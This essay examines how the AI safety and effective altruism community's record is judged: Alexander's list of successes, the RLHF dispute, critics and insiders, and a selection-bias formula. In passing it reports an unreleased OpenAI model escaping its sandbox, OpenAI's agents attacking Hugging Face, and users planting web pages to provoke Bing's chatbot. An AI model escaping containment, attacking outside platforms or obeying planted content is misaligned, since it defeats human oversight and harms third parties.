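Within a week of Altman's return to OpenAI, Scott Alexander complained that effective altruism had a similar problem. In *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), he estimated that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and was now saving around 50,000 a year. That is more lives a year than the United States would save by ending gun deaths, AIDS and melanoma and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11. Alexander thought outsiders came across effective altruists only "when we screw up", because few people follow malaria. He added that a movement that does more things is more likely to have a scandal.

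Alexander's evidence for this was mostly what people were posting on social media that month. The claim also fits AI less well than malaria, because outsiders had noticed some of the movement's political successes and disliked them. His list includes *Politico*'s accusation that effective altruists were taking over Washington.

The AI part of the list mixes finished work with promises and positions of influence. Three years later, several of the items look different.

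| Item on the 2023 list | What became of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its resources for a team working on future superintelligence | The team never got the promised computing power, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| Companies letting the evaluator ARC Evals test their models | ARC Evals became METR, an independent organisation that still tests leading models |
| Two seats on OpenAI's board | Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had already lost them when Alexander wrote |
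| The Biden administration's measures on AI safety | President Trump revoked the main order in January 2025 |
| Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce | It became a permanent institute, now called the AI Security Institute |
| A poll in which 70 per cent of US voters wanted governments to prioritise extinction risk from AI | Politicians showed less appetite for safety rules in 2024 than in 2023 |

The list also includes the founding of Anthropic, which people still judge in opposite ways.

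The promise of computing power is the clearest disappointment. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team who said it had never received the promised share. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Tech Brew later summarised a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. When Alexander published his list, the promise was four months old, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known whether it was being kept.

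A similar figure reappeared in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) described the extra compute used by the new safeguards. This doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, since monitoring today's models is different from research on controlling much stronger ones. OpenAI made these changes after the escape, and it would be hard to show that the promise had anything to do with them.

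In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded the research organisation from which ARC Evals grew, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios described him as joining both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, noted that an agreement with California's attorney general required the non-profit to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline, and only two of the non-profit's 11 directors now meet that condition. The agreement explains why OpenAI needed a new director, but not why it chose someone from AI safety.

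### Whether a list of successes can settle anything

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who studies AI, replied to Alexander's essay when it was shared on the EA Forum (Pablo, 2023). He agreed that effective altruists had done some really good things but argued that the essay didn't show they had done more good than harm. Many of the movement's leaders think AI is the most important cause. By that standard, saving 200,000 lives is worth about as much as lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, even if future generations aren't counted. Lifland thought the attempt to remove Altman might have changed that risk by more, and that nobody yet knew in which direction.

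Lifland also pointed out that people in AI safety disagreed about whether several items on the list were good, including Anthropic and the method used to train ChatGPT. Alexander had counted control of OpenAI's board as an accomplishment, then treated the board's firing of Altman as one of the movement's mistakes.

Ben West of CEA defended the essay because he thought Alexander was trying to persuade sceptics who care about lives saved today and would have been put off by arguments about tiny changes in extinction risk. Lifland accepted that this was probably the intended audience, but replied that the title implied a defence of the movement on its own terms, and that people who care most about the far future were sharing the essay without that caveat. Alexander later admitted one mistake, and Lifland said the admission answered part of the criticism. Lifland thought effective altruism had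 more likely than not been good for the world.

Lifland is right that nobody can work out a total from a list of successes. The same objection applies to the critics Alexander was answering, who judged the whole movement by two failures.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method Lifland called controversial, is the best example of an item that people place on both sides. In its usual form, people say which of two answers from an AI model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly.

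Christiano began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to collect judgements from real people instead of simulating them. According to Alexander, at least two of the original paper's six authors were effective altruists, and the first feedback came from volunteers in the effective altruist and rationalist communities. An early attempt with language models looked unpromising, but a larger team finished a working version in 2019, and colleagues later applied the method to OpenAI's products.

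Alexander listed RLHF as an achievement because many people consider it the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Critics within the AI safety community think RLHF did harm by helping create ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race.

Christiano defended the work in early 2023, arguing that researchers had to solve the simple version of the problem before they could study harder ones, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, rely on the same techniques. A working system also let researchers observe failures they had previously only predicted. He made what he called a wild guess about the harm, which was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

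Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the harm was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. He was comparing this with total AI spending of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano said he could probably accept an effect of that size, but thought that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by only about one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected more of the new money to go directly into building general AI, and worried that Google and Microsoft had started to race each other.

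They disagreed mainly about what OpenAI could have done without RLHF. Christiano thought it could have trained a similar chatbot on well-written example conversations. Habryka doubted this, and soon pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in February 2023 and became notorious for hostile replies. A well-informed guess was that Microsoft had not used RLHF on it. If so, Bing's behavior is some evidence for Habryka's view, but it may have had other causes, because Bing also searched the web and users planted pages there to provoke it.

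Christiano also said somebody would certainly have developed RLHF eventually. This reduces his responsibility for the harm but also the credit he can claim. If another team would have done the same work a year later, the community brought forward both the safety and commercial benefits by a year. Habryka recalled that people who defended the work had also told him it probably wouldn't happen without them. They would need to explain why only the benefits depended on them.

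But the benefits and harms of having RLHF a year early aren't necessarily equal. An extra year helps safety only if researchers can use it. Christiano considered this the most convincing objection to his work, because most of the follow-up research he had planned didn't succeed with the models of the time. The models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked with smaller models.

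### Quiet institutions

RLHF attracts this much scrutiny because it contributed to a famous product. Training programmes, independent evaluators and government AI institutes make up much of what the community has built, but they have not contributed to a comparably famous product.

The training programme MATS, which grew from five fellows with Open Philanthropy's support, is well documented. Berger wrote that graduates of MATS and similar programmes had worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and on tests for dangerous abilities, and that one recent graduate had won a best-paper award at a leading AI conference. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the programme is clear, but the programme's contribution to its graduates' careers is much harder to judge, since people who win places on a competitive course might have done well without it. Comparing fellows with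 applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, as it would with grants. Even then, readers would disagree about whether joining a leading AI company counts as a success.

Independent evaluators have left more useful evidence of their work. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to check whether models could help carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. These institutions did not have to adopt the tests, so their use is evidence that the work was good. Outsiders usually cannot see whether a test result changed a company's decision, for example by delaying a release. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such decisions private, and a company might have made the same choice after its own tests.

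The community's part in government institutes is the hardest to trace. Alexander wrote that the movement had helped the British government create its taskforce and had "probably" helped the Biden administration, though he said he had no inside knowledge. Some smaller contributions are on record. Arcadia Impact, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised expert software engineers who design tests for the British institute and help build the platform it uses to share them. Christiano worked for the American institute under two administrations. People from the community thus helped run and equip the institutes, but governments might have created them anyway. Britain created its taskforce in the months after ChatGPT's release, when many governments were looking for a response to AI.

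In a 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, a sceptic made this objection about most of the community's work. They doubted that Australia's plans for an AI safety institute owed much to campaigners, because ministers mostly talked about deepfake pornography and jobs. They also thought companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway, since customers don't want products that nobody understands. Another participant replied with a rough citation count, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of other companies. Customer demand alone would not explain such large differences. But the participant called the search behind the count "dumb", and leading laboratories publish more influential research on most subjects.

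A third participant agreed that any single example raises awkward questions, but thought that the community's influence was obvious across the whole field. They said some of it is hard to document because effective altruism has such a bad name in many places that it can be better if people don't connect a success with it. A civil servant who got the idea for a policy from an effective altruist may have good reason not to mention it, and the effective altruist may prefer it that way. Critics cannot check successes that people deliberately keep quiet, so they are entitled to discount them. But some of these successes are probably real, so the public record understates what the community has done by an unknown amount.

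### Correct predictions

People do notice the community's correct predictions. A forecast has a date and an author, and once the event happens, anybody can compare it with the forecast without having to work out what would have happened otherwise.

The journalist Dylan Matthews is a prominent example of someone who changed his mind this way. In 2015 he attended a large effective altruism conference and was alarmed by how much of it was about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. He named people he had met there who went on to do important work, including Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and did much to establish interpretability, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.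 Matthews also praised two forecasters from the community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate, although both greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

Matthews concluded that he should trust this group much more, even when its predictions sound absurd. He now considers forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth, which he would once have dismissed, though he still thinks they are unlikely.

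Berger made a similar judgement about his own organisation in 2025. He quoted Holden Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and said that this view and the investments in the field that followed from it looked "very prescient in hindsight". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress with Open Philanthropy's support, has also won praise from outside the community. *The New York Times* included it in its 2024 Good Tech Awards.

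Berger was assessing his own organisation's record, and Matthews now works there, so neither is a neutral judge. Both were also recalling forecasts that had come true. Matthews did link to an essay about the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists who made some very poor predictions, but he did not go through the AI safety community's own misses. For example, Christiano's first language-model projects took more than twice as long as he had expected. Karnofsky's forecast was also cautious, and other people gave higher figures. If the event happens, a 10 per cent estimate looks far better than 1 per cent but worse than 50 per cent.

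A good forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster made anything safer. The sceptic on the forum accepted that the community had been right about the pace of AI, and called this a huge change of mind, having once considered a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic. But they still doubted that the community had reduced the danger. Another participant suggested that early work on AI safety might have made things worse by encouraging the founders of the leading labs, who shared the belief that AI would be enormously important. If so, the correct prediction contributed to the harm.

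Successful prevention can even make a forecast look wrong. Suppose researchers warn that the next generation of models will help criminals attack hospitals, and companies respond by adding safeguards that work. No wave of attacks follows, and critics may remember the researchers as alarmists. If the companies had ignored the warning, the attacks would have proved the researchers right. Someone who judges the community by its famous predictions will therefore give it more credit for ignored warnings than for warnings that people acted on.

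The community also didn't always act early on predictions it got right. In the same review that called the 2016 forecast prescient, Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to fund technical safety research.

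## Who does the reviewing, and what they look for

In September 2026, after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The following week, a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. The people behind these attacks wanted to win an argument about regulation, not to learn how the AI safety community makes decisions, and they picked the parts of the community's past that would help them.

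Other reviewers also choose which decisions to re-examine, though usually more carefully. Journalists, critics, insiders and funders have access to different information and want different things from a review, so they tend to choose different decisions.

### Journalists

Reporters can obtain leaked documents, read court papers and talk to people who dislike each other. But they need stories the public will want to read today, so they usually examine a past decision as part of a story about a recent event.

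An earlier prompt of this kind was Carrick Flynn's run for Congress in Oregon in 2022. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), which appeared a few weeks before FTX collapsed, opens with Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. A political action committee set up by Bankman-Fried provided $11 million in support, and one constituent called the candidate "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn lost the primary. Few decisions about AI safety give a reporter a date, a large sum, a visible defeat and local people with strong opinions, as this campaign did.

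In a September Axios article, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) explained effective altruism in a few hundred words. Scribner mentioned Bankman-Fried's fraud, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, and the movement's ties to Anthropic's early staff and funders. Scribner covered all the years of spending on AI safety in one sentence and named no recipients. Scribner left out the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman, although it was the only time that people with ties to the movement tried to use formal power over a leading AI company.

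Some reporters have a financial connection to the community. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of fellows at Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and other newsrooms. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *Examiner*, a conservative outlet, objected that the fellows amplify these donors' fears about AI. The fellows also have a reason to avoid stories about how the donors have spent their money. Anyone could check whether they do by reading their published articles.

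### Political opponents

Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the White House memo, which a political adviser to President Trump wrote from outside the administration, and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the effective altruist network, and called Anthropic's ties to it, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot". The adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to the rest. Much of the memo was about beliefs, including supposed views on abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds". Neither Amodei describes themselves as an effective altruist.

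The memo contained little review of any decision. The themes that Curi and Caputo list do not include the firing of Altman, which would have supported a claim that the movement wants control of AI. Sources told them that Trump's allies saw Dario Amodei as an easy opponent in the midterm campaign because of his politics and his warnings about safety. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, says opponents of regulation had a broader motive, which was to discredit public worry about AI before it led to laws. This effort may not have worked, since a *Politico* poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

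The administration's attack on effective altruists' careers and money had begun earlier. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to turn people against the technology. Sacks also pointed to Bankman-Fried's money.

The most detailed version of this charge came from the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) accused effective altruists of planning a campaign for a slowdown in advance and exploiting three events of that summer and autumn to promote it: an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, an open letter from AI company employees called *Pacing the Frontier*, and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from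 Anthropic.

Wang cited jobs and donations as evidence. Two small nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had used the EA Forum since 2015 and was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had earlier received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Wang also noted that two members of Congress who had taken donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

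Most of these links are easy to check. They are good evidence that people who favour a slowdown share employers and funders, but weak evidence of a plan, since Hedley became a director at Longview more than a year after FTX collapsed, and members of Congress often respond to alarming news within days. Wang did bring up a specific Future Fund grant, which hardly anyone had done in the years of argument about FTX, but used it to link Bankman-Fried to Hedley and did not discuss what Longview achieved with the money.

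### Academic and activist critics

University critics mostly work from published books and papers, and effective altruists have published a great deal of philosophy. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott observe in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that many people have disparaged the movement's moral philosophy but few have studied how it practises philanthropy. Their paper does so by comparing how effective altruists categorise, rank and measure in three areas of their work. A scholar can refute an argument about future generations without permission, but assessing a funder's choices requires records or interviews, and the people who would have to provide them gain little from doing so.

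Activists who used to belong to the community have better access. Torres worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and turned against effective altruism soon after a colleague there called it "the devil" in 2019. A whistleblower at a public relations firm later told Torres about the $10 million limit on the publicity budget for Will MacAskill's book. Torres says most effective altruists learned of the country house near Oxford from Torres's tweet. The September 2026 essay also mentions a chateau in the Czech Republic that the community bought with Bankman-Fried's money.

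Torres lives on subscriptions, and the September essay includes an appeal for 97 more paying readers. This income makes Torres independent of the community's funders, but it rewards the most embarrassing examples. A country house, which has a price and can be photographed, makes a more embarrassing example than the grants that Open Philanthropy failed to make in 2023, though those grants may have mattered more to AI safety.

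Critics with opposite politics use FTX in their arguments. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing *New Republic*, opens with FTX under a headline that presents the movement as a justification for billionaires' wealth. Strom, writing for conservative readers the month before, used FTX to criticize Anthropic. Neither critic relies on new facts about the fraud.

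Two critics from the technology industry also wrote long essays just before the Defense Department's post or in the week after it. Duncan, a software engineer, argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) that people who had heard Coxon's warning should know about the subculture behind it. Duncan's examples include psychological workshops that former participants described as coercive, a programme for breeding smarter children that an AI institute promoted, and a splinter group whose members have links to six deaths. These cases may affect how far an outsider should trust the community, but they are evidence about people's conduct and ideas more than about any decision on AI.

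Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer whose readership has overlapped with the rationalists' for nearly 20 years, criticized how the movement reasons rather than any scandal. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, argued that the movement reasons in an abstract, heavily formal way, uses little evidence from practice, and then feels strongly obliged to act on its conclusions. Its members put careful probabilities on events within a model but seldom doubt the model. Rao thought this made their growing influence over AI a problem in itself. To test this criticism, somebody would have to find decisions that went wrong because of this habit of mind, and Rao names none in his general statement of the case.

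### What 17 insiders named

In interviews published in the spring of 2024, 17 AI safety experts answered a standard list of questions about the dangers of AI and the community's work. One question was whether the community had made, or was making, "any big mistakes". The experts included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. The interviewer grouped their answers into themes.

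| Mistake | Experts who raised it | Disagreement among the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments about AI | 9 | Hubinger said there had been no capable general models to experiment on |
| Being too insular | 8 | One thought that jargon has its uses |
| Communicating badly | 6 | Some wanted less extreme language and one wanted more |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 | One thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm |
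| Not thinking independently | 4 | None reported |
| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 | One saw a need to work both with them and against them |
| Calling for a pause | 3 | One favoured a pause |
| Neglecting policy and the public | 3 | None reported |

The published summary mentions neither FTX nor the firing of Altman. The interviews came out within months of the firing and of Bankman-Fried's sentencing, so the experts would have remembered both. They may have thought of FTX as one man's crime and of the firing as a company's internal fight. The question was also about continuing faults, and the interviewer could have dropped a subject that only one person mentioned. The omission is therefore weak evidence that insiders thought these episodes unimportant, but it does suggest that crises dominate public argument much more than experts' answers to an open question.

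Nearly everything on the list is a habit, and the founding of the three companies is the only item with a date. The experts also named more omissions than outside critics do, such as neglecting policy and failing to ally with AI ethics researchers or prepare clear arguments before AI risk became a mainstream subject. Nobody named a small grant that failed, and the experts had no chance to name quiet successes because the question asked only for mistakes.

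The counts need caution because, as the interviewer warned, this was a loose collection of conversations and not a representative sample, and not every subject came up in every interview. Nine people objected to the reliance on theory, but the other eight did not necessarily approve of it. Even in a random sample where everyone had considered every item, 3 out of 17 would be compatible with a true share between about 6 and 41 per cent.

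A more serious objection is that most of the experts were close to one funder, Open Philanthropy. Cotra worked there, and several others worked for organisations it had supported. Three of the 17 complained that the community was too close to AI companies, but the summary contains no complaint about Open Philanthropy's choices, not even the $30 million grant that had tied it to one of those companies.

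Readers of the interviews disputed some of the alleged mistakes. One thought the early focus on technical work might have been right, because the first members were so bad at politics that their political work would probably have failed or done harm. A declared enemy of the movement suggested that it had made no serious mistakes, had already won, and held more power than its supporters realized.

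### An insider's history of the field

In 2026, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked on forecasting and AI governance began publishing a five-part history of the field on LessWrong. It names people and is much less polite than the interviews. The researcher argued that anyone who sets out to change the world accepts close scrutiny, and admitted not showing the text to most of the people in it.

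The history's main charge is that the alignment community planned to advance safety faster than AI capabilities, and then did the opposite. The community's ideas, money and staff helped start two leading companies that are now intense rivals. The history attributes this to a recurring error, in which people decide that an outcome is inevitable, join in because they think it will make little difference, and end up doing much to bring it about. Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk about building advanced AI before Google is a central example.

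The 2017 grant to OpenAI is another. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in pledges, so $30 million looked like about 3 per cent of its funding. But OpenAI received only $133 million in donations in total, according to a TechCrunch report that the researcher cites, which makes the grant more than 20 per cent of the donations.

This figure is relevant to the old argument over whether the grant made any difference, whose participants did not know how much of the pledged money OpenAI could use. The participant who compared research to drawing balls from an urn had estimated a gain of about 3.5 percentage points for a lab that already had $200 million. The same calculation gives about 9 points for a lab with $103 million from other donors. But the original donors might have paid more of their pledges if Open Philanthropy had refused, so the larger figure does not measure what the grant actually changed.

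The history also examines one omission in unusual detail. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments about AI in 2007, but for years he gave great weight to MIRI's lack of endorsements from recognised experts. He changed his mind after prominent people praised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy then gave most of its AI safety money to prestigious institutions. In 2016 it gave MIRI only $500,000, about a tenth of what a Berkeley centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell received at around the same time. In 2017 an Open Philanthropy employee justified the small sums partly by saying that MIRI's mathematical research had won little support among AI researchers. The history objects that most of those researchers did not yet take the danger seriously.

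This complaint meets the conditions for fairly criticizing a failure to act better than most such complaints do. MIRI existed and wanted money. Open Philanthropy had the funds, its job was to choose grants, and it had studied MIRI closely and published its reasons. It is still unclear whether giving MIRI more money would have helped.

The most popular reply said that a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 might have made things worse, because MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a very small team and the money could have paid for an attempt. Asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, the commenter cited its statements from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's recollection. The author answered that MIRI intended to solve the mathematics first, so its plan could fail without doing much damage. The author now works on the same kind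 of mathematics and acknowledged that readers might see a vested interest, but had taken five years in the field to be convinced of its value. An early contributor to this research replied that it was great fun but had little to do with the AI systems that companies are building.

Another commenter questioned whether anyone had made a mistake. They argued that it was easier to make AI more powerful than to make it safe, and that any warning about the importance of AI was bound to persuade some people to race towards it. If no available plan would have produced a better balance, a bad result does not prove that anyone decided badly. A third reader asked the author to address people who think it is good that Anthropic exists, because it has done more safety work than whatever company would have taken its place. The author replied that this argument tends to rest on the company's confidence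 in its own good intentions, and that real scientific progress on alignment would be a better test.

The charges in the opening instalment do not include FTX or the vote to remove Altman. A commenter mentioned FTX in one sentence, blaming utilitarian ethics for it but not for OpenAI.

### Funders

Funders know more about ordinary decisions than any other reviewer. They have the applications, including the ones they rejected, and reports from the people they paid. They benefit from learning what works, but they can do that in private. Publishing the findings may embarrass grantees and annoy donors, so funders mostly publish judgements on whole programmes or explanations for a change of course, such as Alexander Berger's admission that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly. Independent evaluators face some of the same pressure, and the researcher Nuño Sempere left some of his verdicts on grants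 unpublished.

Outsiders have little power to insist on a review. One EA Forum contributor had the impression that Open Philanthropy funded most effective altruist activity and that many members assumed its leaders were partly accountable to them, but that the leaders mostly disagreed. If so, the people who depend most on these decisions have no recognised right to an explanation.

### Where the lists meet

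Insiders and outsiders agree most about the labs. Scribner cited the OpenAI grant and the ties to Anthropic, five of the 17 experts thought the companies' existence was probably bad, and the 2026 history centres its case on both companies. People inside and outside the community also signed the November 2026 statement on Anthropic. However, Trump's allies object that people worried about AI have gained influence in the industry and may slow it down, while the insiders who object think these people have sped it up.

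The two sides also share complaints about reasoning and isolation. Rao's complaint about abstract arguments resembles one that nine experts made. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues, as eight of the experts did, that researchers worried about AI built an intellectual world of their own and may have given up some of the strengths of universities along with the drawbacks. The two sides disagree about policy. Wang thinks that effective altruists have far too much influence on lawmakers, while three of the 17 experts thought that the community had neglected policy work for too long.

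FTX, the scandals and the country houses are prominent in outsiders' lists and nearly absent from insiders' lists. Both leave out quiet institution-building. The philosopher Peter Singer answered the administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) by pointing to charities for the world's poor. Donors had given these charities $1.4 billion through the evaluator GiveWell, which expects them to save over 340,000 lives. These successes, which the critics had left out, are not evidence about the movement's decisions on AI.

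### Why insiders hold back

Legal advice kept witnesses quiet after FTX, but insiders also have reasons to stay quiet in ordinary years. Many safety researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and contracts limit what some of them may say about an employer, in some cases for life. Their shares can be worth far more than their salaries. According to Duncan, Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, and gave them up.

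People who work at AI companies still speak openly on some subjects. Within hours of Coxon's resignation, Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there really believe AI could kill everyone. An employee who warns about the danger can still think the company is the best place to reduce it. Saying that nobody should have founded the company would be harder, because it would put the employee's own job in question. One reader of the 17 interviews remembered hearing that, at an international meeting on AI safety, every academic had signed the joint statement and nobody with a purely corporate position had. This is hearsay, but the list of signatories would be easy to check.

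Dependence on a single funder probably discourages criticism of small decisions more than criticism of large ones. A researcher who criticises the founding of OpenAI joins hundreds of others and risks little, but one who criticises last year's grant to a rival group may be the only one to do so, and the same few grantmakers will read both the criticism and the researcher's next application. Funders may not hold criticism against anyone, but applicants can't know that beforehand.

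Some insiders also think that public criticism does harm. A reader of the interviews warned that movements often fail because of infighting, and that collecting people's complaints about their colleagues is a good way to make enemies. This is a reasonable worry when opponents are looking for material, as they were in 2026. But it discourages complaints about a grant, which identify whoever approved and received it, more than complaints that the community is too insular, which offend nobody in particular. This may be part of why the 17 experts named habits.

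Friendship has a similar effect, even on outsiders. Rao, who has many friends in the movement, wrote of generally not publicizing opinions that might hurt a friend and being candid in private instead. Rao stopped doing this in September 2026, after concluding that the movement had become too powerful to ignore.

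## How selective review distorts the overall record

Reporters, critics, insiders and funders each choose which decisions to examine, and most people know the AI safety community's record only through those choices. A short formula gives the size of the resulting error. Let f be the share of decisions that fail, a the review rate for failures, and b the review rate for successes. Failures then make up this share of the reviewed decisions:

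fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

fa is the share of all decisions that failed and were reviewed, and (1 − f)b is the share that succeeded and were reviewed.

Suppose the community made 200 decisions, of which 60 failed and 140 succeeded, and reviewers publicly examined 40 per cent of the failures but only 5 per cent of the successes. That makes 24 reviewed failures and 7 reviewed successes, so failures are 77 per cent of the reviewed decisions but only 30 per cent of all decisions. Even if all 31 reviews were accurate and fair, a reader who studied them all would think that the community usually fails.

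The error depends on the ratio between the rates at which failures and successes are reviewed. The full set has 3 failures for every 7 successes, and a failure is eight times as likely to be reviewed, so the reviewed set has 24 failures for every 7 successes. If reviewers doubled both rates, they would examine 48 failures for every 14 successes, and the failure share would still be 77 per cent. More retrospectives would reduce the error only if they covered a different mix of decisions.

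Readers may get an even more lopsided impression than this, because some decisions attract many articles. If each reviewed failure in the example led to five articles and each reviewed success to one, 94 per cent of the articles would be about failures.

The formula also requires every decision to be either a failure or a success, and some of the most reviewed decisions are neither. Supporters would count the founding of Anthropic among the 140 successes, and critics would count it among the 60 failures. The formula applies best to decisions whose results people roughly agree on, such as a grant for a project that never started.

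### Correcting for the review rate

Anyone who knew the review rates could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. In the example, 24 reviewed failures divided by 0.4 gives 60, and 7 reviewed successes divided by 0.05 gives 140, which are the true numbers. Each reviewed success counts as 20 because it represents itself and 19 others that nobody examined. Statisticians routinely do this with surveys, giving more weight to people who were less likely to be in the sample.

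Selective publication has distorted the record of antidepressant trials. Drug companies that want approval in the United States must register their trials in advance with the Food and Drug Administration, so the regulator knows about trials that never reach a journal. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, followed 105 antidepressant trials from the regulator's files to the journals. The regulator judged 53 trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials (98 per cent) and 25 of the others (48 per cent), so negative or questionable trials made up 32 per cent of the published trials but 50 per cent of all the trials.

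But de Vries and colleagues knew the two rates only because they had the regulator's list, and anyone with the list can count the failures directly. The AI safety community has no such register. A reviewer who sees 24 failures and 7 successes therefore has to guess how much more likely a failure was to be reviewed than a success, and the estimate of the overall failure rate depends almost entirely on that guess.

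| How much likelier a failure is to get a review | Estimated share of decisions that failed |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 77% |
| Twice as likely | 63% |
| 4 times | 46% |
| 8 times | 30% |
| 16 times | 18% |

All five rows are consistent with the same 31 reviews, so readers can choose the row that matches what they already think of the community, from mostly incompetent at the top of the table to mostly successful at the bottom.

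Survey researchers have a version of this problem. They set each person's chance of being in the sample, but they don't know each person's chance of answering. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains that they have to estimate it, which adds another source of error. They can usually estimate it from things they know about everyone, such as age or address. The worst case is when the chance of a missing answer depends on the answer itself, as when people with high incomes are less willing to state their income. According to *Instability of inverse probability weighting methods* (2025), when no general solution is available, statisticians can recover the full picture only by assuming a particular model of why the data are missing. Reviews of decisions are in this worst case, because whether anyone examines a decision depends on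 how it turned out, and that outcome is missing for the unexamined ones.

Even with the correct review rates, the estimate is rough when those rates are low. In the example, chance could easily have produced 4 or 10 reviewed successes instead of 7. The corrected number of successes would then have been 80 or 200, and the estimated failure share 43 or 23 per cent.

Review rates also change over time, so a correction based on an old rate can mislead. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals had reported 11 per cent of the negative trials of 12 older drugs in a way that matched the regulator's verdict, compared with 47 per cent (7 of 15) for four newer drugs. Registration rules had tightened in the meantime. Among the trials that de Vries and colleagues followed, journals had published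 only 16 of 43 negative trials before 2004, but they published all 25 trials completed in 2004 or later, nine of which were negative. Somebody who applied the old rate to the newer trials would estimate about 24 negative trials instead of nine, and would conclude that 60 per cent of the newer trials had failed when 36 per cent had. In the AI safety community, a correction based on how people wrote about decisions before FTX collapsed would probably be just as wrong for 2026, when the White House and the newspapers were both looking for material.

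Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A reviewer could try the same method to estimate how many of the AI safety community's decisions failed. Suppose reporters examine 20 failures and insiders examine 15, with five examined by both. If the two groups chose independently, the total would be about 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. But they don't, because a crisis attracts both. If that raised the overlap to ten, the estimate would drop to 30 and miss half the failures.

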